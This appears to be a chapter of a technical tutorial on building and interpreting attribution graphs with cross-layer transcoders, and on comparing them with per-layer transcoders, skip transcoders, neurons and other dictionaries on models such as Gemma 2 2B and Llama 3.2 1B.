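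## How features are linked into an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how one prompt led to one prediction. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt, the CLT's reconstruction errors, and the tokens the model predicts as likely to come next. Each edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. To build the graph, a program runs the model once, makes the computation linear, and then does one backward pass for each node whose inputs the researcher wants to know. Researchers can simplify the graph by grouping related nodes into supernodes.

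### A replacement that matches exactly

A program such as circuit-tracer first runs the prompt through the original model. At every layer and token position, it records the residual stream that enters the MLP layer and the layer's output. It also records the attention patterns, which are the weights each position gives to earlier ones, and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divided the stream. It then applies the CLT's encoders to the recorded streams to find which features are active and how strongly. A feature that is active on three tokens becomes three nodes, because its inputs and effects can differ between positions.

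A researcher could simply run the replacement model, with the CLT's predictions in place of the MLP outputs, and study that. But its errors compound from layer to layer. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on only about half of the test prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds the missing part of every MLP output back in:

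$$e^{l} = y^{l} - \hat y^{l}.$$

Here $y^l$ is the actual output of MLP layer $l$ at one position, and $\hat y^l$ is the CLT's prediction of it. The error $e^l$ is a fixed vector for this prompt and becomes an error node in the graph.

With the errors added, the output matches the original model's exactly. The first MLP layer receives the same stream in both models, so the same features are active, and the prediction plus the error equals the real output. The second layer therefore receives the same stream, and the same is true of every later layer. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it.

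The local replacement model's match with the original model is not evidence that the CLT is good, because error nodes would make up the difference even for a CLT with random weights. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

The last adjustment is to hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values the model computed on the prompt, which leaves the output unchanged. Attention then only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results, and normalisation only divides by a fixed number. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function.

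### The weight of an edge

Everything between one feature's activation and a later feature's pre-activation is now linear, so a single number describes the direct effect. For a source feature $s$ in layer $l_s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer $l_t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\,l_s \to l}\big)^{\top} J \; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\,l_t}.$$

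Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, the vectors $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\,l_s \to l}$ are the decoder vectors of $s$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\,l_t}$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from where $s$ writes it to where $t$ reads it, so it is different for each $l$. The sum stops before layer $l_t$ because $t$ reads the stream before that layer's MLP output is added.

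Feature $s$ from the three-layer example shows how this works. Suppose it is active on a new prompt, again with an activation of 2. It writes $(0.5, 0)$ to layer 1 and $(0, 1)$ to layer 2 for each unit of activation. Feature $t$ sits in layer 3 at the same token, with encoder vector $(0.5, 1)$. If attention plays no part, $J$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and the edge is

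$$2 \times \big[(0.5, 0)\cdot(0.5, 1) + (0, 1)\cdot(0.5, 1)\big] = 2 \times (0.25 + 1) = 2.5.$$

The decoder vector of $s$ for layer 3 doesn't count, because $t$ has already read the stream by then.

If $t$ were at a later token, $s$ could reach it only through attention. Suppose an attention head in layer 3 (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) copies vectors unchanged from the position of $s$ to that of $t$, with an attention weight of 0.4. The edge would then be $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$. In a real model, $J$ adds up every route through heads and the residual stream. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features, but $J$ can be computed without listing them.

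The backward pass computes this sum. It starts from the encoder vector of $t$ and works down through the frozen model, treating all MLP outputs as constants. At each earlier layer and position it produces a gradient, a vector that measures how much the pre-activation of $t$ would change in response to a write to the residual stream there. A source's edge to $t$ is the dot product of this gradient with what the source wrote, so one pass gives all the incoming edges of $t$. In the example, the gradient at $t$'s own position is $(0.5, 1)$ at every layer.

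Older methods of finding feature circuits either switched off each feature in turn, which takes one run of the model per feature, or used gradients to approximate the result. Hanna and colleagues note that the approximations are faster but less accurate. In the frozen model, the gradient is exact because the function being differentiated is linear.

Edges from tokens and errors use the same formula, with the token's starting vector or the error vector in place of the decoder vectors. For edges into an output node, the vector the model uses to score that output token replaces the encoder vector. Tokens and errors have no incoming edges, so every chain of edges starts at a token or an error.

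### A small graph, worked through

Feature $t$ has two more inputs on the new prompt. A token contributes 1.5 directly. The CLT's prediction for layer 2 is off by the vector $(0, -1)$, and this error contributes its dot product with $(0.5, 1)$, which is −1.

| Source | Edge into $t$ | Share of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $s$ | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Token | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Error at layer 2 | −1 | 0.2 |

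The edges add up to 3, which is exactly the pre-activation of $t$. The pre-activation is the dot product of $t$'s encoder vector with the stream. Because the stream is a sum of vectors from tokens, features and errors, this dot product equals the sum of the encoder vector's dot products with each of those vectors. In CLTs that use bias terms, such as the published ones for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the pre-activation also includes a constant that doesn't depend on any other node.

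The sign of an edge matters when reading a graph. In the 18-layer model's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. Another runs from the Jordan features to basketball features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Together, the paths explain why the model answers with a sport and why that sport is basketball.

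### Influence through many steps

An edge measures only a direct effect, but a feature can also affect a node indirectly, through other features. To account for these indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the target node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. For $t$ these shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and the influence of one node on another is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them.

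If $\hat A$ is the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then $\hat A^2$ contains the paths of two steps, $\hat A^3$ those of three, and so on. The influence matrix is

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series always ends, because edges never lead back to an earlier point in the computation.

Suppose $s$ gets its input only from the token, and $t$ is the only node that feeds the output. Then $t$ has an influence of 1 on the output and $s$ has 0.5. The token has 0.3 through its direct edge to $t$ and 0.5 through $s$, for a total of 0.8. The error node has 0.2. If the graph has several output nodes, a node's influence is the average of its influences on them, weighted by each output token's probability.

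Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it measures importance and ignores direction, so two large inputs that cancel each other out will both look important. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but in this example that would remove the error node from the calculation, even though the error lowered $t$'s pre-activation by a quarter.

### Two scores for a graph

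Zhuo and colleagues define the replacement score as the tokens' share of influence on the output. Every path back from the output ends at either a token or an error, and the influence of these sources sums to 1. In the example, the score is 0.8. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the score less precisely, as the fraction of paths from tokens to outputs that run entirely through features. Read literally, this would always be 100%, because error nodes have no inputs and so no path from a token can pass through one.

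The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Feature $t$ has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and feature $s$ has a share of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so the average over the two features is $(0.8 + 0.5)/1.5 \approx 0.87$.

Completeness is more lenient than the replacement score because it counts an error only against the node it feeds, while the replacement score accumulates errors along a path. If each feature in a chain of five gets 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from errors, the completeness score is 0.8, but only $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ of the influence traces back to tokens. Long chains therefore lower the replacement score much more than completeness, so the replacement score favours CLTs, which tend to give shorter paths than PLTs.

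Neither score works well for comparing prompts of different lengths. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose with conversation length across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The paper does not establish why.

A low score can still be a useful warning. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could see the features behind the refusal but not what had activated them. Such text is very different from most of a CLT's training data.

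### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues discard most of the graph. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. They then score each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the top-scoring edges that make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

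The 80% isn't 80% of the model's answer. Every node along a path gets credit for it, so in the small example the token, $s$ and $t$ all count the same path in their influence. To find out how much a pruned graph still explains, Ameisen and colleagues recompute its scores with the discarded nodes counted as errors. They did this at four thresholds for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of an invented security group:

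| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 increases completeness by 0.17 but leaves more than four times as many nodes to read. The default is a reasonable start, and a higher threshold is worth trying when a step in the circuit seems to be missing. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand.

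circuit-tracer uses the same thresholds. Hanna and colleagues list its main defaults in their guide to the library:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Output nodes | The 10 most likely tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability |
| Feature nodes | At most 7,500 |
| Backward passes per batch | 256 |
| Node threshold | 0.8 |
| Edge threshold | 0.98 |

With these settings, a graph takes at most about 30 batches of backward passes. When a prompt has more active features than the limit, the program needs to pick the most important ones before it knows all the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe a method that starts from the outputs, estimates which features influence them most, computes the inputs of those features, and updates the estimate. Features that the program hasn't reached yet count as errors.

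Pruning and training both make a graph sparse, and using some of each works best. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 and estimate that a CLT's L0 should be five to ten times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph. For a graph with about 10 features per token, the CLT should have roughly 50 to 100 active features per token. Someone who downloads a checkpoint can't change its L0, so they can only adjust the pruning threshold.

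### What carries over to other prompts

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

As with per-layer transcoders, though, part of each edge stays the same from prompt to prompt. For the edge from $s$ to $t$, this part is the factor of 1.25, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. A researcher could in principle learn the replacement model's general algorithm by reading the virtual weights between all features.

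In practice, many large virtual weights are meaningless. Millions of features share one residual stream, so most pairs have some overlap by chance, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the strongest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. They got better results by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

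$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. More of the game feature's top connections made sense after this step. But the weighting is so strong that some connections with tiny virtual weights rank near the top. It also hides cases where one feature keeps another inactive, because the two are rarely active together.

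Restricting the set of features makes the connections easier to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-number sums they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, they could interpret most of the connections. Features that detect a number fed the lookup-table features, which fed features for properties of the sum.

### Why the model attended where it did

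An attribution graph includes the information that attention moved between positions, but not why attention moved it, which is sometimes the most interesting part. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output, so it shows only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. The graph omits that the model attended to that name because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Researchers call this behaviour induction and have traced it to particular attention heads.

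Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model correctly answered B. The graph traced the answer to features active on the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention to option B. The researchers write that this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

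Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this problem. Before a head decides how to divide its attention, it gives each earlier position a score. The score depends on the stream $x_q$ at the current position and the stream $x_k$ at the earlier one. If both streams are sums of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

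$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big).$$

An attention head's matrix $W_{QK}$ doesn't change with the prompt. It determines a weight for each pair of features, with feature $i$ at the current position and feature $j$ at an earlier one. Each pair adds the product of its weight and the two activations to the attention score, so a pair with a weight of 0.5 and activations of 2 and 3 adds 3. The full score also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions gives a list of reasons why the head attended to a position.

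For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only when calculating attention scores and only for the 3% to 10% of heads that mattered most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to whichever option had "correct answer" features active on it, and moving these features to other options supported this explanation. It remains unclear how the model identifies 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from the question.

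They also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses broadly similar features on the word "banana" to answer whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. But different heads carry the information, which the edges alone would not have shown. One set is most active when the colour fits the object, and another when it doesn't.

A single edge between CLT features can run through many chains of attention heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance between the layers, so there is no practical way to divide the edge among heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one layer of attention. The steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were used to avoid. The group had also tried adding sparse features for attention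 to transcoder graphs, but error nodes dominated the results.

The method also explains attention scores better than it explains the final attention pattern, which depends on how the scores at all positions compare. A head may attend to one word mainly because the other words had low scores. In models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama and Gemma, the scores also depend on the distances between tokens, which the features don't capture.

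Lin and colleagues announced the most accessible tool of this kind for small models. It works on Qwen3 1.7B and gives sparse attention features their own nodes. Selecting one of these features shows the pairs of features that best explain why it attends from one position to another. The release has no equivalent for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

### Features that stayed silent

The graph contains only active features, so it can't show that a feature mattered by being off. Suppose another feature in the small example had an edge of −4 into $t$. The pre-activation of $t$ would fall from 3 to −1, so $t$ would switch off and disappear from the graph, along with that edge.

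Ameisen and colleagues found an example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has features for being unable to answer a question. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress these "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but an ordinary graph of the invented answer doesn't include those features.

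A researcher who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can have the program add it to the graph. Finding such a feature among millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and the other about the made-up "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one of the two. This works when the researcher can think of a good contrasting prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. This would not need a contrasting prompt, but they haven't tried it.

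### Graphs for something other than the next word

A graph normally explains why the model gave certain next tokens a high score, but the method works for any target that is a linear function of the residual stream. circuit-tracer lets users choose particular tokens, the difference between two tokens' scores, or a direction in the stream as the target. The difference is useful for comparing two possible answers, because a feature that raises both scores equally gets an edge weight of zero.

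In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used this freedom to study concepts that a model represents without putting them into words. For example, a model that reads a toxic quotation in a harassment report may continue with a harmless word such as "removed". A graph for "removed" explains that word but doesn't directly explain how the model recognised that the quotation was toxic.

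They started with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from the residual stream. A probe with direction $\theta$ has the score $\theta \cdot x$ on a stream $x$. To build a graph for the probe, they used $\theta$ in place of the target's encoder vector. If a probe with direction $(0, 1)$ read the stream just before the third MLP layer in the example above, the edge from $s$ to the probe would be $2 \times (0 + 1) = 2$.

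Palit and colleagues did this with CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. On each prompt they built one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. The table gives the average probe score and, in brackets, how often the model's next token changed:

| Model and concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features |
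|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) |

Some of the drop in probe scores is nearly automatic, since the graph picks out features that write in the probe's direction. For toxicity, removing these features left the next token unchanged in both models, which is more informative because it suggests that detecting toxicity and choosing the next word rely partly on different features. The separation is incomplete, because removing the features shared by the two graphs lowered Gemma's toxicity score further, to 36.5, and changed the next token in 38% of cases. Removing the probe-only features had no effect for truthfulness in Llama, where the probe reads layer 1 and there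 are few earlier features to remove.

Palit and colleagues also tried to predict a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph alone. For Gemma, they used 35 measures of the graph, such as how concentrated the influence is in a few nodes. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the probes' actual accuracy (1 is perfect), compared with 0.08 when using only the probe's layer. The more accurate probes had graphs in which a few strong features carried most of the influence. The test covered only about 100 probes (four concepts at 26 layers), and the pattern was weaker in Llama 3.2 1B.

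## How cross-layer transcoders compare with the alternatives

The steps for building an attribution graph are the same whether it uses CLT features, PLT features, or the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues chose CLTs because the resulting graphs were simpler and more complete, and they measured the difference on their 18-layer model.

### Running a model without its MLP layers

In the hardest test, they ran the replacement model without adding the CLT's errors back and counted how often its most likely next token matched the original's. The prompts were random short passages from the Pile, excluding its books. They kept a passage only if the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%, which removed easy tokens that almost any replacement would get right.

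The largest CLT, with 10 million features, matched the original model on 50% of these prompts, and PLTs matched less often. The CLT's average reconstruction error was 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. An error of that size recurs in all 17 layers that have an MLP, and the errors compound.

### Path length and amplification

The two designs differ most clearly in how many steps separate the prompt from the answer. Ameisen and colleagues count the edges on every path from a token to the output and take the average, giving stronger paths more weight. In the small graph worked through above, the token reaches the output in two steps with a strength of 0.3, and in three steps, through feature $s$, with a strength of 0.5. The average path length is

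$$\frac{2 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.5}{0.8} \approx 2.6.$$

On an analogy about capital cities, the CLT's graph had an average path length of 2.3 and the PLTs' graph had 3.7.

Part of the gap comes from amplification. On the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt described earlier, the PLTs have a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces this chain with layer 1 features, whose decoders account for what the later layers add.

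A long chain also loses influence to error nodes at every step, which lowers the replacement score much more than completeness. Ameisen and colleagues show this effect on a second prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Path length, capital analogy | Replacement score, "telephone" | Completeness score, "telephone" |
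|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PLTs | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the PLTs account for each single step about as well as the CLT does. The gap in replacement scores is roughly what the PLTs' extra steps would produce. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the measured 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so some of this agreement may be luck.

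These are single examples, but the averages over 260 prompts show the same pattern. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns. However, the shorter paths may not accurately reflect the model's computation.

### Comparisons at equal size

The comparison above gives both dictionaries the same number of features, which favours the CLT. With 17 layers, a CLT has five times as many weights as PLTs with the same number of features. When Ameisen and colleagues matched training compute instead, the CLT was better on some metrics and about equal on others. It needed far fewer features to reach the same performance, which made up for the extra compute each feature required.

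Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries with roughly equal numbers of weights. By the formulas above, the PLTs had about 2.4 billion weights (131,072 features per layer), the CLTs 2.3 billion (32,768) and the incremental CLTs 1.8 billion (98,304). They trained each dictionary on 100 million tokens and computed the replacement score on 260 curated prompts. They put an extra token at the start of each prompt and left it out of the attribution, because GPT-2's first token has an unusually long vector that distorts the results.

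CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same L0, as long as no more than a few hundred features were active per token, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". The advantage that Ameisen and colleagues saw at equal feature counts therefore shrinks, but does not vanish, when the PLTs have the same number of weights as the CLTs and four times as many features.

CLTs also beat PLTs on Llama 3.2 1B, where the choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK made little difference. This is reassuring for users of the published ReLU checkpoint. The test did not include Gemma 2 2B, whose 26 layers make the extra weights of a CLT harder to justify. With equal feature counts, a CLT has 3.75 times as many weights as PLTs for GPT-2 and 7.25 times as many for Gemma 2 2B. PLTs for Gemma 2 2B could therefore have over seven times as many features as a CLT with the same number of weights.

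*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares CLTs and PLTs on ViT-B/32, a transformer that classifies images, and finds almost no difference. CLTs matched or slightly beat PLTs when they replaced MLP outputs only at the summary position, which the model uses to classify the image. When they replaced MLP outputs at every position, the two performed similarly, and both got much worse when the replacement covered all layers. The test measured only how well the model still worked, so it did not examine the structure of the graphs, where CLTs had their main advantage on language models.

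### Skip connections

A skip connection, the linear map from an MLP layer's input straight to its output, is a cheap way to improve a PLT. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added one to a TopK transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no sparsity limit. For Llama 3.2 1B, it adds about 4 million weights per layer, under 1% of the trained dictionary's weights.

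Skip transcoders and SAEs were trained for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on 8 billion tokens each, with 131,072 features and 32 active per token. Replacing the MLP output with the SAE's output raised the model's text-prediction loss by 1.50% on Llama and 1.60% on Gemma, compared with 1.00% and 0.53% for the skip transcoder. The skip transcoders' features also got higher interpretability scores.

They did not train plain transcoders for these two models, so the effect of the skip connection can't be separated from that of predicting the output. It can be for Pythia-160M, where, with 32 active features each, a plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, an SAE by 1.10%, and a skip transcoder by 0.73%.

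In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0 but no better replacement scores, except when very few features were active. Paulo and colleagues had expected the lower error to lead to better circuits too.

Their explanation is that a skip connection passes errors along. The residual stream entering a layer is a sum of vectors from tokens, features and earlier errors, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ transforms all of them. Suppose 30% of the skip term comes from earlier errors. The whole term still lowers the reconstruction error if it brings the prediction closer to the real output, but that 30% counts as error in the replacement score because those paths start at error nodes.

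The result also suggests that a CLT's extra decoders do more than carry a linear signal forward. With skip connections, a PLT feature reaches later MLP outputs too, because each later layer's $W_{\text{skip}}$ transforms what the feature wrote. A set of skip PLTs therefore resembles a CLT in which every feature has to use the same map between layers. If the extra decoders did little more than carry a linear signal, skip PLTs should do about as well as CLTs. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs improved on ordinary PLTs overall, because the gain in reconstruction outweighed the errors they passed on, but they still fell short of CLTs.

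Incremental CLTs gained more from a skip connection. Without one, they only matched PLTs of similar size, but with one, they did about as well as full CLTs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues were still investigating why. If the result holds for larger models, it would matter more than the skip PLT result, because an incremental CLT has far fewer weights than a full CLT with the same number of features.

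### A closer output does not mean a better graph

The GPT-2 fine-tuning experiment described earlier used skip PLTs and a training loss that gave equal weight to the reconstruction error and to the divergence between the replacement model's output and the original model's. Fine-tuning brought the two outputs closer together but slightly lowered the replacement score.

The unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, so reconstruction alone probably does not explain the lower score. The score may be lower because the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the final output without making any step easier to trace back to the prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a heavier weight on reconstruction might have helped, but they did not pursue it.

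Neurons show the same split between output and reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. On their own, these neurons gave a worse reconstruction than always predicting the average output. With one trained linear map added per layer, they matched the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error remained much higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours the neurons because the linear maps were trained partly to reduce output divergence, while transcoders normally train on reconstruction alone.

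Neurons did less well in attribution graphs. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 units active per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found both CLTs and PLTs much further ahead of neurons. The newer result makes neurons a reasonable fallback for a model that has no good transcoders.

### How sparse to train

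The advice to train a CLT with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should keep is based on a test with GPT-2. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained ReLU CLTs at several sparsity levels and pruned each CLT's graphs by different amounts, counting pruned features as errors.

Among graphs of the same final size, moderately pruned ones had higher replacement scores than unpruned ones from very sparse CLTs or heavily pruned ones from very dense CLTs.

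A likely reason is that sparse training and pruning choose features for different purposes. Sparse training keeps the features that best reconstruct the MLP outputs at each token, including information the model stores for much later words, while pruning keeps those that influenced one particular answer. A moderately dense CLT gives pruning enough candidates to choose from. If the CLT is too dense, each feature carries only a little of the computation, and pruning discards too much of it.

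For the Llama 3.2 1B CLT of Draye and colleagues, the result of applying the rule depends on whether the L0 of 22.5 is per layer or a total for all layers. If it is per layer, about 360 features are active per token, and the pruned graph should keep 36 to 72 of them. A ten-token prompt would then leave 360 to 720 nodes, which is a lot to read by hand. If it is the total, the CLT is so sparse that pruning should remove very little, and a graph would have to keep only a handful of features per token to follow the rule.

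### A CLT as one of several baselines

The most recent direct comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B comes from *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), a paper about a different method. Sparse-to-sparse (S2S) trains the features at each layer to predict which features will be active at the next. Training starts with the last layer, whose features learn to predict the model's output, and works backwards to the first. S2S uses 32 active features per layer. The baselines include a CLT and an end-to-end SAE, which is trained on the model's output as well as on reconstruction.

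All the dictionaries are 16 times as wide as the residual stream and were trained on the same billion tokens. In the table, output divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities change when a dictionary's prediction replaces the residual stream after one layer (lower is better). Causal importance measures how much more the divergence rises when the strongest one to eight features are switched off (higher is better).

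| Method | Divergence, Gemma 2 2B | Importance, Gemma 2 2B | Divergence, Llama 3.2 1B | Importance, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.096 |
| Transcoder | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.135 |
| CLT | 0.062 | 0.172 | 0.064 | 0.169 |
| Crosscoder | 0.057 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.182 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.046 | 0.205 | 0.049 | 0.199 |
| S2S | 0.041 | 0.251 | 0.041 | 0.242 |

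The CLT beats the ordinary transcoder on both models. On Gemma its divergence is 11% lower, but at equal width it has about seven times as many weights, and Kaneko and colleagues say they did not match the sizes. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers used the features to steer Gemma's text towards positive or negative sentiment, with the overall change in output held equal. The probability of positive sentiment moved by 0.167 with the transcoder, 0.181 with the CLT and 0.213 with S2S.

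The table is evidence that CLT features are far from the best available for steering a small model, but it doesn't show that S2S is a better tool for tracing circuits. The divergence and importance tests replace one layer at a time, and the steering test, which intervenes at every layer, measures only control over the output. The comparison includes neither attribution graphs nor replacement scores, so short paths don't count in a method's favor. The crosscoder also beats the CLT, but it can't be used to trace a computation because its features depend on layers the model has not yet run.

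They report training times on Gemma 2 2B of 8.2 hours for the SAE, 12.3 for S2S and 34.4 for the CLT, each on one A100 processor with 80 GB of memory. A CLT of this width has about 32 billion weights, and ordinary training would need about 320 GB for the weights and running averages. They must have used a memory-saving method, so the 34.4 hours is a poor guide to how long training would take with other software.

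### Error nodes in a small model

Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 that Ameisen and colleagues show for "telephone", but the scores are not comparable because they come from different prompts. The example that Draye and colleagues display, 'The opposite of "large" is', is a simple prompt that needs few steps, and its replacement score is 0.77. Even at a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes.

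CLTs reconstruct smaller models more accurately. The 18-layer model's largest CLT had an error of 11.5%, while the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, despite having three times as many features and more than twice as many active per token. The open CLTs for small models are much smaller than either, which offsets some of this advantage. Draye and colleagues' Llama CLT has about a million features and leaves 25% of the variance unexplained. Because variance is squared, the typical error vector is about half as long as the variation the CLT is meant to capture. A 12-token prompt has 192 of these error vectors, one for each layer and position.

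The errors also vary by depth. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer of Qwen3-8B 10 active features, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Letting the CLT choose how to divide its features among the layers cut this by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the hardest layers and raised the replacement and completeness scores, but it worsened the fit in the last nine layers.

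If Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B follow this pattern, errors are largest where a graph's intermediate steps usually are. Suppose Gemma works out the capital of the state containing Dallas partly through "Texas" and partly through a direct association between Dallas and Austin. If the CLT reconstructs the "Texas" step badly, the graph shows the direct path and some error nodes, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model skipped the step. When a graph has large error nodes in the middle layers, a missing step is weak evidence that the model skipped it. Before relying on that evidence, a researcher should check the layers and tokens of the largest error nodes, and trace the prompt again with the PLTs or the larger Gemma CLT.

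### When a per-layer transcoder is the better choice

Trained CLTs already exist for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so the compute needed for training is no reason to avoid them. They are the better default for tracing a computation from the prompt to the answer, because their paths are shorter and less of the computation is lost to reconstruction error.

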